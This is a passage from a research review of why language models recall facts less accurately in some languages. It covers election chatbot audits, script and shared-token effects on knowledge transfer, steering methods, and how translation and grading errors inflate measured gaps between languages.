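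A gap can appear even in a language that has plenty of text and uses the Latin script. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six current chatbots on US elections for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 questions that a voter might ask, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five that contained a false or misleading claim. In June 2026, each model answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on.

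Analysts compared the answers to the voter questions with official sources. They found that 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish answers. Outdated or inaccurate answers made up 12% of the total in English and 18% in Spanish. Incomplete or unclear answers account for about 64% of the 16-point gap between the languages. These answers were mostly correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot.

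| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are derived from the declines that de la Fuente and colleagues report. GPT-5.5 lost only 7 points in Spanish, so a gap of 20 points or more is not inevitable. The result for Meta's Muse Spark is less comparable because the team had to use its website by hand but reached the other models through APIs.

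Models' answers to "Can I vote by mail?" were complete and accurate 77% of the time in English and 42% of the time in Spanish. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer, so length doesn't explain the gap. The models also cited similar kinds of sources in both languages. Literal translation caused some of the problems, such as confusion between polling places and county election offices.

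Some errors came from laws that had changed recently. Arizona voters have five calendar days after the election to correct a signature problem on a mail ballot, but every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days in at least one language. The team deliberately chose states with recent changes or disputes, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for the whole country. People also judged whether each answer was complete. Analysts reviewed 300 answers to the questions where the English and Spanish grades differed most, to check that the grading standard was the same in both languages.

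The gap nearly disappeared on questions with a false claim. The models rejected the claim in 91% of the English answers and 89% of the Spanish ones. Fact-checkers have extensively covered many of these claims, such as those about fraud in the 2020 election. A model can also pass just by rejecting the claim, without listing every exception to a rule. However, 81% of the English answers directed the user to a reliable source, compared with 69% of the Spanish ones.

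An earlier test found more errors in both languages. Fortune (2024) reported that more than half of the Spanish answers about that year's election contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. The two tests used different questions, models and grading, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much chatbots have improved. The 2026 figures may already be out of date for ChatGPT, because OpenAI announced in October that it provided official voting information across languages (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026).

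### Current leading models

Developers' own results suggest that the strongest models now do well in many languages, but averages can hide weak results in some languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, averaged 94.0% across 42 languages on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam questions. The languages range from French to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Fable 5.1 also averaged 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages.

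Anthropic published only these averages. If 35 of the 42 languages scored 95.5% and the other seven averaged 86.5%, the overall figure would still be 94.0%, but the error rate would be three times as high in those seven (13.5% compared with 4.5%). Multiple-choice questions also don't measure how often a model invents facts when it writes its own answers.

Google's ECLeKTic is a harder test of factual recall in 12 languages, with questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly, the lowest rate among the models compared. This rate is also averaged across languages, and it counts only wrong answers, so a model can lower it by declining to answer.

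*HalluScore* (2026) compares multilingual models with several built for Arabic. GPT-5 and Claude Opus had the lowest hallucination rates on its adversarial questions, which are designed to mislead, at 31.1% and 34.7% respectively. Their overall rates were lower. Even models built for Arabic, such as Fanar and Noon, had high hallucination rates on questions about Arab culture.

### How length, refusals and question type affect the gap

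Much of the conflict between these studies comes from their different measures. Suppose a complete answer needs 20 facts. In English, a model states all 20 and gets 18 right. In another language, it states only ten and gets nine right. The error rate is 10% in both languages, so a study like that of Obaid ul Islam and colleagues would find no gap. But the English answer contains 90% of the needed facts and the other one 45%, so a study like that of Berman and colleagues would find a large gap. The English answer also contains two false statements and the other only one, so a simple count of errors would make English look worse.

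Both studies found that models tended to write longer answers in languages with more text or more speakers, although Berman and colleagues saw this only with the larger Llama model. This difference in length may help explain the larger gaps in the biographies that Chataigner and colleagues tested in 19 languages, because their score penalised answers with few claims. Length isn't the whole explanation, though, since Spanish answers in the election audit could be long and still leave out the deadline.

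MUCH and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* measure the share of answers that contain at least one error, which rises with length. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims contains an error 65% of the time and one with 20 claims 88% of the time. If models write longer answers in English than in Icelandic, length alone should make the error rate higher in English. The higher rates in Icelandic would then be harder to attribute to length, although false alarms by the detector could still explain some of them.

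Whether refusals are counted can change which language has the higher error rate. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions in each of two languages. In English it gets 80 right and 15 wrong, and declines to answer 5. In the other language it gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. English has the higher error rate as a share of all questions (15% against 10%), but the lower rate as a share of questions answered (15.8% against 16.7%).

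| Measure | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 15% | 10% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions answered | 16% | 17% |
| Wrong answers and refusals, as a share of all questions | 20% | 50% |

A chatbot can look more accurate, about as accurate or much less accurate in one language than in another, depending on the measure. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), an audit of ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, used a measure that gives the last of these results. Failure rates were above 50% in Russian and Chinese, but the audit counted both false claims and answers that gave no information as failures. A chatbot that often declines to discuss the news in Chinese would score badly even if it stated nothing false.

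A change in how often a model answers can also look like a change in its knowledge. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, declined fewer questions on a factual test than Mythos 5 did. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and the difference between the two stayed about the same. Similarly, if a model guesses more often in one language than in another, its error rates can differ even if its knowledge is the same in both.

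Refusals don't explain every gap. *FactNet* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, by now an old model, gave false answers to 22.4%, 35.7% and 44.1% of the questions it attempted in three tiers of languages. It declined only 2.1% to 3.5% of the questions, so counting refusals differently would change these rates by less than two points. But the questions use English labels in all three tiers, as in "When was Albert Einstein born?" The differences may therefore reflect lower accuracy on subjects recorded mainly in languages with less text, rather than on questions asked in those languages.

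The type of question also matters within a single language, most clearly in the election audit. The same six models had a 16-point gap between English and Spanish when explaining voting rules and a 2-point gap when rejecting false claims. An average over both types would depend on how many of each the test included.

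## Recalling facts across scripts

English and Spanish share a script, so script can't explain the gap between them in the election audit, but it might explain other gaps. To find out, researchers need facts that a model probably learned in one language, which they can then ask about in other languages, some with the same script and some with a different one. A cross-script question, such as a Japanese question about a fact from Portuguese Wikipedia, is written in a different script from the one in which the fact is mainly recorded.

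### ECLeKTic

In *ECLEKTIC*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in the Wikipedias of 12 languages. They sampled 100 articles from each Wikipedia, all with at least 100 views in 2023 and no counterpart in the other 11. For example, the voice actor Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German, has a page only in German.

Gemini wrote a question from the opening sentences of each article. Annotators dropped questions about general knowledge and added context where a foreign reader would need it, so a question about the TV series *Survivor* specifies the Israeli version. The final set has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. The method relies on the assumption that if a language's Wikipedia has no page on a subject, other text in that language rarely mentions it either.

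ECLeKTic's transfer score covers only the questions that a model answers correctly in the source language, the one with the Wikipedia page. It is the share of these that the model also gets right in another language:

transfer = P(right in the other language | right in the source language).

If a model answers 20 questions correctly in Portuguese and 12 of those 20 correctly in French, its transfer score from Portuguese to French is 60%. Ahmad and colleagues' directional consistency has the same form, with English as the source language.

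In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro was the best model overall, with an average transfer score of 65.0%. Its scores for individual language pairs ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian). These extremes are based on very few questions. ECLeKTic has only 28 questions from Portuguese and 16 from German, and with at most 28 questions, a score of 23.5% can only be 4 out of 17.

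The overall pattern is more reliable than the extremes. Transfer was high among the seven languages in Latin script, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the other six. Japanese facts also transferred better to Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese, than to other languages.

Differences in script don't fully explain how well facts transfer. Facts from Hindi transferred to other languages at an average rate of 78.6%, but facts from other languages transferred to Hindi at only 59.6%. No other language in the set uses Devanagari, so both directions involve the same difference in script. One likely reason for the gap is that the model handles questions less well in Hindi than in most of the other languages.

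Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly strong hints and measured how often it answered correctly in both languages. It did so 34.5% of the time with no hint, 41.4% when the prompt named the source language, and 47.4% when the prompt also gave the title of the article in that language. The title sometimes gives away the answer, as it would for the question about who dubs Brad Pitt, so part of the gain from adding it may not reflect better recall. With the source passage in the prompt, the model reached 94.3%. Since it could usually read a passage in one script and answer in another, its main difficulty was recalling the fact.

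### MultiLoKo

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) used a less strict rule for choosing facts, which allowed it to cover 31 languages. The team started from the 6,000 most visited pages of each language's Wikipedia. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (specific to the language, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (known worldwide, such as YouTube), and the team dropped topics rated above 3. Native speakers wrote 500 questions per language. Translators then translated the non-English questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages. A MultiLoKo topic can have an English Wikipedia page, so a model may have learned the fact in English too.

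The mother tongue effect is a model's score on local questions in the local language minus its score on the same questions in English. It averaged 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.1 for GPT-4o. These models usually do best in English, but they recalled local facts better in the local language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed an apparent effect of 24 points only because the grading program couldn't parse the format of its English answers.

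Even when a model scores equally well in two languages, it may get different questions right in each. Hupkes and Bogoychev took the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one of two languages and calculated the share it answered correctly in both. No model exceeded 46%. For example, a model that answers 30 of 100 questions correctly in each language would score about 46% if it answered 19 of them correctly in both, because it would have answered 41 correctly in at least one.

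Hindi was an exception to the mother tongue effect, because the models answered questions about Hindi topics better in English than in Hindi. Answering in English required them to cross from one script to another, but they are also much better at English. A fair test of script therefore has to account for a model's ability in each language.

### Script or reading ability

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, did this for five open reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models were two versions of Qwen3 (with 30 and 235 billion parameters), GLM-4.5-Air, GPT-OSS-120B and Olmo-3.1-32B. The team ran them on ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo and used a regression to estimate how much each factor contributes to the chance of a correct answer:

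P(correct) = a + b × (reading score) + c × (same script) + other terms.

The reading score is the model's accuracy on Belebele in the question's language. Belebele gives the model a passage that contains the answer to each question. "Same script" is 1 if the question and the source language share a script and 0 otherwise. The other terms control for differences between the models, the difficulty of each source language's questions, and whether the two languages are related or identical.

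| Factor | Effect on ECLeKTic | Effect on MultiLoKo |
|---|---|---|
| Reading score (from 0 to 1) | 0.999 | 0.937 |
| Same script | 0.121 | 0.133 |
| Same language family | not significant | not significant |
| Same language | not significant | not significant |

Suppose a fact is recorded mainly in Spanish, and a model reads Spanish, Indonesian and Korean equally well. According to the ECLeKTic figures, its accuracy should be 12.1 points higher in Indonesian, which shares the Latin script with Spanish, than in Korean. Its accuracy in Spanish should not be measurably higher than in Indonesian.

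Overall, reading scores still explained more of the variation in the results than script did. A reading score 12 points lower reduced accuracy about as much as a change of script. Bandarkar and colleagues' description of the gap as primarily a script barrier applies only to what remains after accounting for how well a model reads each language.

The regression also can't fully separate the effect of sharing a script from the effect of using Latin script. In ECLeKTic, apart from questions in the source language itself, nearly all same-script questions are in Latin script. MultiLoKo pairs each language only with English, so its same-script pairs are all in Latin script too. Some of the 12 to 13 points could therefore come from an advantage of Latin script, in which most training text is written. More pairs that share a non-Latin script, such as Russian and Ukrainian or Hindi and Marathi, would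 help separate the two effects.

### Supplying the original name

A model may fail a cross-script question because it doesn't connect the name in the question with the name it learned. To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro find the source-language forms of the key names in each ECLeKTic question. They then made three of the models begin their reasoning with a line stating the original name. In the control, the line omitted the name.

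| Model | Cross-script, control | Cross-script, with name | Same script, control | Same script, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 20.7% | 24.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1% | 28.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 31.2% |

Adding the name raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on cross-script questions and 0.5 on the others. This supports the idea that names are part of the problem, but probably a small part. The average gap between same-script and cross-script questions was 6.5 points with the control line and 5.0 with the name, so the name closed about a quarter of it. The improvement looks even smaller compared with the 12.1 points from the regression, but that comparison is rough because the published regression values imply an average accuracy of about 45% on ECLeKTic, well above the accuracy in this test.

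The team also tried to teach two models to work out the original name. Gemini wrote examples of reasoning about which name a translated question might refer to. GPT-OSS-120B trained on 599 of these examples and Qwen3-30B on 387. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1% to 18.9%, or about 37 more correct answers out of 4,608. It gained 1.2 points on questions in non-Latin scripts and 0.7 on those in Latin script. Because the examples taught a way of reasoning rather than the facts in the test, even a small gain suggests that the models had some facts they weren't recalling. But the team reports no comparison with training on other kinds of reasoning, which might also have helped.

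### Whether translation makes the questions harder

Cross-script questions may be harder because of how they were translated. A little-known monastery or singer often has no agreed spelling in another script, so a translator has to invent one. Even a person who knows the fact might not recognise the name. ECLeKTic's translations are especially prone to this problem, because annotators checked them with English as an intermediate step. A Korean name in a Hindi question may have been written in Latin letters first.

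Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that it affects only the regression. Their other two experiments measure how much models improve on the same questions, so the questions' initial difficulty shouldn't matter.

This reply is only partly convincing. Supplying the original name would raise accuracy on cross-script questions if a poor translation had made the name unrecognisable, but also if the model couldn't connect two correct spellings. The 2.1 points could come from either cause. Researchers could separate the two by showing the translated names to people who know both languages and keeping only the questions whose names they recognise.

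Grading could also add to the gap. In a cross-script question, the model often also has to write the answer in a different script, and the grader, Qwen3-30B, has to accept its spelling. Smaller models made many mistakes when matching names during verification, so the grader may have marked some correct answers wrong.

### Facts that a model has but doesn't recall

Changing the language a model reasons in can recover far more facts than supplying a name. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. Besides ECLeKTic, they used CLIKE, a set of facts that Wikipedia covers in all of the dataset's 13 languages. The table shows accuracy on CLIKE when a model answers directly, reasons in the language of the question, translates the question into English first, or considers where the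 fact comes from and then chooses a language.

| Question in | Direct answer | Same language | Through English | Chosen language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5% | 72.6% | 66.5% | 75.5% |
| French | 64.4% | 70.7% | 70.5% | 74.9% |
| Russian | 50.2% | 58.1% | 63.8% | 67.5% |
| Hebrew | 49.4% | 62.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| Arabic | 43.3% | 52.1% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| Japanese | 39.3% | 52.6% | 67.2% | 66.8% |

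Using a chosen language raised scores by 17 to 28 points for the four languages in non-Latin scripts, compared with 9 for English and 10.5 for French. The gap between English and Japanese shrank from 27 points to 9. No method gave the models new information, so they must already have had many of the facts they failed to recall when answering directly.

English isn't always the best language for a model to reason in. On ECLeKTic, reasoning in the language of the question added 6 points, going through English added 9, and letting the model choose added 15. The five models that Bandarkar and colleagues studied nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question, and still had a gap between scripts.

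Another explanation is that models' answers vary more in some languages. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, distinguish errors that vary between attempts from consistent errors. If a model correctly answers "Pepin" in half of its attempts and gives a different wrong name in each of the others, its most common answer will be "Pepin". If it usually answers "Clovis", which is wrong, taking the most common answer won't help. Combining several answers raised transfer scores by up to 12 points in their tests, which suggests that much of the gap comes from errors that vary.

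The CLIKE results suggest a smaller role for random variation. Across all languages, a single attempt with reasoning in the language of the question was right 62.1% of the time. Diskind and colleagues found that a majority vote over 13 such attempts was right 61.2% of the time, and combining them another way raised this to 64.0%. When the model could choose a language for each of the 13 attempts, the majority vote was right 75.0% of the time. Changing the language therefore improved accuracy much more than repetition alone. The two studies used different models and methods, so both explanations may hold to some extent.

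### Removing facts from Persian training text

None of these studies can show exactly where a model learned a fact. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled this by training their own models. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained almost entirely on English and computer code, and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They chose 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton, and removed them from the Persian text in different ways.

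To test a fact, they gave the model five versions of a sentence, one with the right answer and four with plausible wrong ones, and counted the version it gave the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The transfer score is again the share of facts the model gets right in English that it also gets right in Persian.

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian | Transfer score |
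|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| No sentences with both the subject and the answer | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| No sentences with the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% |
| Neutral sentences in place of those with the subject | 28.0% | 35.6% |
| Random sentences removed, facts kept | 47.2% | 61.6% |

Removing every sentence that named the subject, such as "Einstein", lowered the transfer score from 59.7% to 39.9%. Removing a similar amount of other text didn't lower it, so the loss came from the missing facts. Much of the apparent transfer from English was knowledge the model had learned directly from Persian.

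Even the 39.9% includes correct guesses. When this model was wrong in English, it still chose the right Persian answer 24.4% of the time. If it guesses equally well on the facts it got right in English, only about a fifth of those facts carried over to Persian (0.205 + 0.795 × 0.244 = 0.399). The true share is probably somewhat higher, since some of the correct English answers were guesses too.

The neutral sentences contained the subject's name in Persian but none of the facts about the subject. If the model had only needed to become familiar with the Persian spelling, these sentences should have helped, but they lowered the score further. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a shallow representation of the name, separate from the facts it had learned in English, or that the repetitive sentences may have harmed its training.

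Facts also transferred better when the English text mentioned their subject more often. With all Persian mentions removed, facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transferred at about the level of guessing, while those about subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million reached 46% to 51%. Subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for the others. Facts about them had a transfer score of 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for general facts.

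This is strong evidence that few facts passed from English to Persian in this model, but it isn't strong evidence that script was the reason, because a control language in Latin script might have shown equally weak transfer. The model is also very small by current standards, and larger models may share more between languages.

### How facts spread during training

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 12 languages in one model, which let them compare scripts. They tested saved versions of OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts. The model's training text is public and mostly English, and they counted how many documents in it contained both parts of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris".

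This count was by far the best predictor of whether the model recalled a fact. Across all languages, the correlation between the logarithm of the count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93. A shortage of text can therefore explain much of the gap between languages, even if script has no effect.

Script seemed to affect how long accuracy kept improving in each language. Accuracy levelled off very early in Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but kept rising in Catalan, French and Spanish. Greek and Turkish help separate the effect of script from that of language family. Accuracy levelled off early in Greek, which is related to English but has its own alphabet, and kept rising in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses Latin letters. Accuracy in Ukrainian also closely followed accuracy in Russian, although the training text contains much less Ukrainian. This suggests that facts can spread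 between languages that share Cyrillic, so the advantage of a shared script may not be limited to Latin.

"Paris" is spelled the same in English and French, so a count of documents containing "France" and "Paris" includes English ones. For the same reason, a model that answers the French question in English still gets it right, but it would fail the Greek question, where the expected answer is Παρίσι. Liu and colleagues checked how identical spellings affected their counts and report that their main findings hold. Even so, some of the apparent transfer in Latin script may be the model repeating an English name.

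In languages that use the other scripts, the model also got some facts right that were rare in the language itself, which the team attributes mainly to transfer from English. Many of these facts have few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on or which religion a person follows, so some of the correct answers could be guesses.

### Shared tokens

Shared tokens could explain why facts spread more easily within a script. The name Clovis is spelled the same in English, French and Turkish, so its tokens can be the same in all three languages. What a model learns about those tokens from English text is then available when a Turkish question contains them. The Russian Хлодвиг and the Chinese 克洛维 share no tokens with "Clovis", so the model has to learn from other evidence, such as translations, that the three names refer to the same king. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest this explanation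 for their results but don't test it.

In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared tokens more directly by training models on pairs of languages and varying how many tokens each pair shared. Models with shared tokens did better on reading comprehension and inference than models with separate vocabularies, and the results generally improved as the overlap grew. Any overlap helped a model relate meanings across the two languages, even if the shared tokens meant different things, like *war* in English and German.

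Transliteration, which rewrites text in another script, can create shared tokens. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, trained 16 small models from scratch, with four groups of eight languages and four ways of writing each group:

- the original scripts
- a phonetic alphabet
- Latin letters
- Latin letters in a cipher, with a different shift for each language, so that "apple" might become "ettpi"

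In the cipher, all languages use the same letters, but words that sound alike no longer look alike, so the languages share few longer tokens. The effect of sharing letters can therefore be separated from the effect of sharing longer tokens.

Plain Latin letters gave the best results in 11 of 12 comparisons on languages absent from the models' first stage of training. In one group of related languages with several scripts, the score for finding names in unseen languages was 63.2% in the original scripts, 67.7% in the cipher and 71.5% in Latin letters. Just over half of the improvement therefore came from using familiar letters, and the rest from spelling similar-sounding words similarly. Results tended to be better when the shared tokens were longer and worse when only single characters were shared.

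The benefit of familiar letters probably doesn't apply to current large models. The small models replaced unfamiliar characters with an "unknown" token, whereas many large models can process any script as bytes and were trained on plenty of Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Even for the small models, Latin letters made little difference in languages they had been trained on.

These two studies also didn't test factual recall. They make shared tokens a plausible explanation for the script gap, but no study in this group has shown that adding shared tokens closes it. Oji and colleagues propose testing this directly by adding transliterated text to the training data and repeating their Persian experiment.

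### Steering models towards consistent answers

Retraining a large model with more shared tokens would be expensive, so some researchers try to change how an existing model answers. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) tried to make Google's Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions have more than one valid answer, such as a question about the nationality of a person with two citizenships.

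Manev compared three methods. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as someone from the target culture. Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations while it writes. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained to make the model more likely to give the answers it gives in the other language.

To measure the results, Manev asked each question many times and compared how often each answer appeared. The distance between two languages is 0 if the answers have the same frequencies and 1 if they have nothing in common. On one set of questions where the languages disagreed, the distance changed as follows:

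| Target language | No change | Persona prompt | Steering | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

The simplest method, the persona prompt, worked best in all three languages. It also changed answers to ordinary questions very little, while steering often made them worse. One version of the Bulgarian steering moved answers about 182 ordinary subjects further from the target and answers about 36 closer.

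All three methods worked in Bulgarian despite its Cyrillic script, and steering and the adapter reduced the distance more than in Spanish. However, one language in another script is not enough to draw a conclusion about scripts, and the model always received its questions in English.

Manev mainly measured whether answers matched, not whether they were correct. If a model is less accurate in Bulgarian than in English, making its English answers more like its Bulgarian ones could introduce errors into English. Ahmad and colleagues measured whether verdicts were correct, and their method, RoSh, moves activations in the opposite direction, towards English. Diskind and colleagues measured both accuracy and consistency. When their models reasoned in all 13 languages and took a majority vote, accuracy on CLIKE rose from 54.6% to 72.3%, and agreement across languages was about 6 percentage points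 higher than the gain in accuracy alone would predict.

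## Separating the model's errors from the test's errors

A model may fail a Hindi question about a Korean singer because it lacks the relevant knowledge, because the translator misspelled the singer's name, or because the grader rejected a correct answer. Answers also vary randomly, so the model might get the same question right on another attempt. Each of these causes can contribute to an accuracy gap between two languages. Researchers separate them by correcting the test and measuring the gap again, or by examining individual failures and assigning a cause to each.

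### Correcting the test

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, corrected MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages. GPT-5 originally solved 97.6% of them in English and 80.0% in French. The grading program deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it read the French 2.000 (two thousand) as 2 and a price of 18,00 as 1800. Reading French numbers properly raised the French score by 10 points. Correcting the questions added 8.4 points in French and 2.0 in English, where some of the originals were also unclear. The gap of 17.6 points therefore splits into

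17.6 = 10.0 (grading) + 6.4 (questions) + 1.2 (remainder).

The remainder is three problems out of 250. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after both corrections.

| | English | French | Russian | Japanese | Chinese | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | 97.6 | 80.0 | 95.2 | 91.2 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5, corrected | 99.6 | 98.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
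| Gemma 3 27B, original | 98.4 | 86.8 | 92.4 | 85.6 | 87.6 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, corrected | 100.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 93.2 | 95.2 | 91.2 |

Gemma's original Bengali score was so low mainly because it often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the program didn't convert. After the corrections, Gemma still scored 9 points lower in Bengali than in English.

The corrected gaps may be too small. Peter and colleagues looked for faults in questions that most strong models had failed, then retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them. This can also remove questions that were sound but hard for the models in that language. Retranslating a random sample of the questions that models had solved would show how much this matters.

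Researchers can also estimate the effect of translation defects without changing the test. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, had language models mark errors in machine-translated exam questions. In one French question, "Wrong", meaning immoral, was translated as *Faux*, which means untrue. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on questions with translation errors, even after the team accounted for faults in the English originals and for whether a model could solve the question in English. The errors mostly lowered scores without changing the ranking of models. The estimate is approximate because even GPT-5.2, the best of the marking models, agreed only moderately with professional linguists about where the errors were.

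*GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) corrected a machine-translated test of agents, which are models that use tools such as web search to complete tasks. In one Arabic task, the expected answer "CUB", the Olympic code for Cuba, had been translated as the word for a lion cub. The average gap to English across three models and five languages fell from 33.7 points to 13.1 after linguists reviewed the tasks. Not all of this improvement came from removing errors, because the linguists also adapted some tasks to local conditions, for example replacing American roads with Korean ones.

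Translation defects can also raise scores. One German translation in the same test contained the answer to its own question. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a less obvious leak, in which translating the question and its answers separately lets grammatical gender give away the right option. Correcting such defects would lower the score in the translated language and widen the gap.

### Assigning a cause to each failure

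*OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest breakdown of errors so far. It measured how well agents complete tasks on a simulated phone, such as finding emails and changing calendar events, so its percentages don't apply to tests of factual recall, although its method could.

The team machine-translated 640 English tasks into Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Seven agents had three attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. All seven scored higher in English than their average across the other ten languages, with gaps ranging from 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6.

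To explain the gap, the team examined the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7. A language model compared failed attempts with successful English attempts at the same task and checked for causes in a fixed order:

1. If the attempt had crashed, the team left it out. This removed 8.5% of all attempts.
2. If the translation had changed what the agent should do, the cause was a translation defect.
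3. If the agent had acted correctly but the grader had rejected the result, the cause was a grading error.
4. If the task and the grading were sound, the cause was an agent failure.

A bad translation that leads an agent into a mistake therefore counts as a translation defect.

The choice of failures to examine also affects the result. A serious translation defect makes every attempt at a task fail, while a careless mistake by the agent may cause only one to fail. The team therefore sampled tasks the agent never solved in the other language separately from those it sometimes solved, and weighted each group by its number of failed attempts.

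| Cause | Tasks never solved | Tasks sometimes solved | All failures, weighted | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 33% | 75% | 55.4% | 50.3–60.7% |
| Translation | 59% | 12% | 34.5% | 29.5–39.1% |
| Grader | 8% | 13% | 10.1% | 7.1–13.5% |

A study that looked only at tasks the agent never solved would have blamed translation for most of the gap.

Caciolai and colleagues also estimate that translation defects made 6.4% of all combinations of task and language unsolvable. This is much lower than 34.5% because it is a share of all combinations, including the many that the agent solved. It also understates the damage, because they count a translation as harmless if the agent succeeded even once, yet the table attributes 12% of the failures on such tasks to translation.

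### How reliable the attribution is

Five linguists checked a sample of the attributions in seven languages and agreed with 128 of the 140 they could decide. They saw the automatic verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. In Japanese they agreed with only 15 of 22, and attributed several failures to the translation rather than the agent.

Some failures could be the fault of either the test or the model. One task asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US", but the user has two American contacts. In English, the singular shows that the user means only one, and the agent asked which one to delete. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark the singular, and in those languages the agent deleted both. The team counts this as a translation defect, although one could reasonably expect an agent to ask before deleting two contacts.

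The failures attributed to the agent may also include some grading errors. The grader counts actions that change something, so an agent that makes a mistake and corrects it can fail even if the final result is right. The classification treats this as an agent failure, but Caciolai and colleagues describe such cases as largely a measurement problem.

The team measured the effect of translation quality more directly by having a weaker model translate the same tasks. With the new translations, two agents lost 4.1 and 3.8 points. One of them, Gemma 4, had also produced the original translations, but the similar losses suggest it gained almost nothing from being tested on them.

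### Calibrating the grader

A grader that is stricter in one language than another can by itself create a gap in scores between them. OmnilingualGAIA2 uses fixed rules for some checks and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to grade free text. OmnilingualGAIA2 first removed examples that assumed English text from the grader's instructions.

They then took 153 recorded English attempts whose verdict depended on the language model, and translated them into the ten languages. People had already judged the English versions. The grader's agreement with those judgements, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.971 in both English and Chinese, 0.957 in Japanese and 0.901 in Hindi. It was lowest in Turkish, which uses the Latin script, at 0.886, so a non-Latin script didn't make the grader less reliable.

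These figures show that translating an attempt rarely changed the grader's verdict. They don't show how well the grader judges text that an agent wrote in Turkish, because nobody judged the Turkish versions separately. In one real Spanish case, the grader rejected a message for misspelling a name as "Dupon", although the agent had correctly written "Dupont". A factuality test would need people to grade original answers in each language.

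### Failures caused by script

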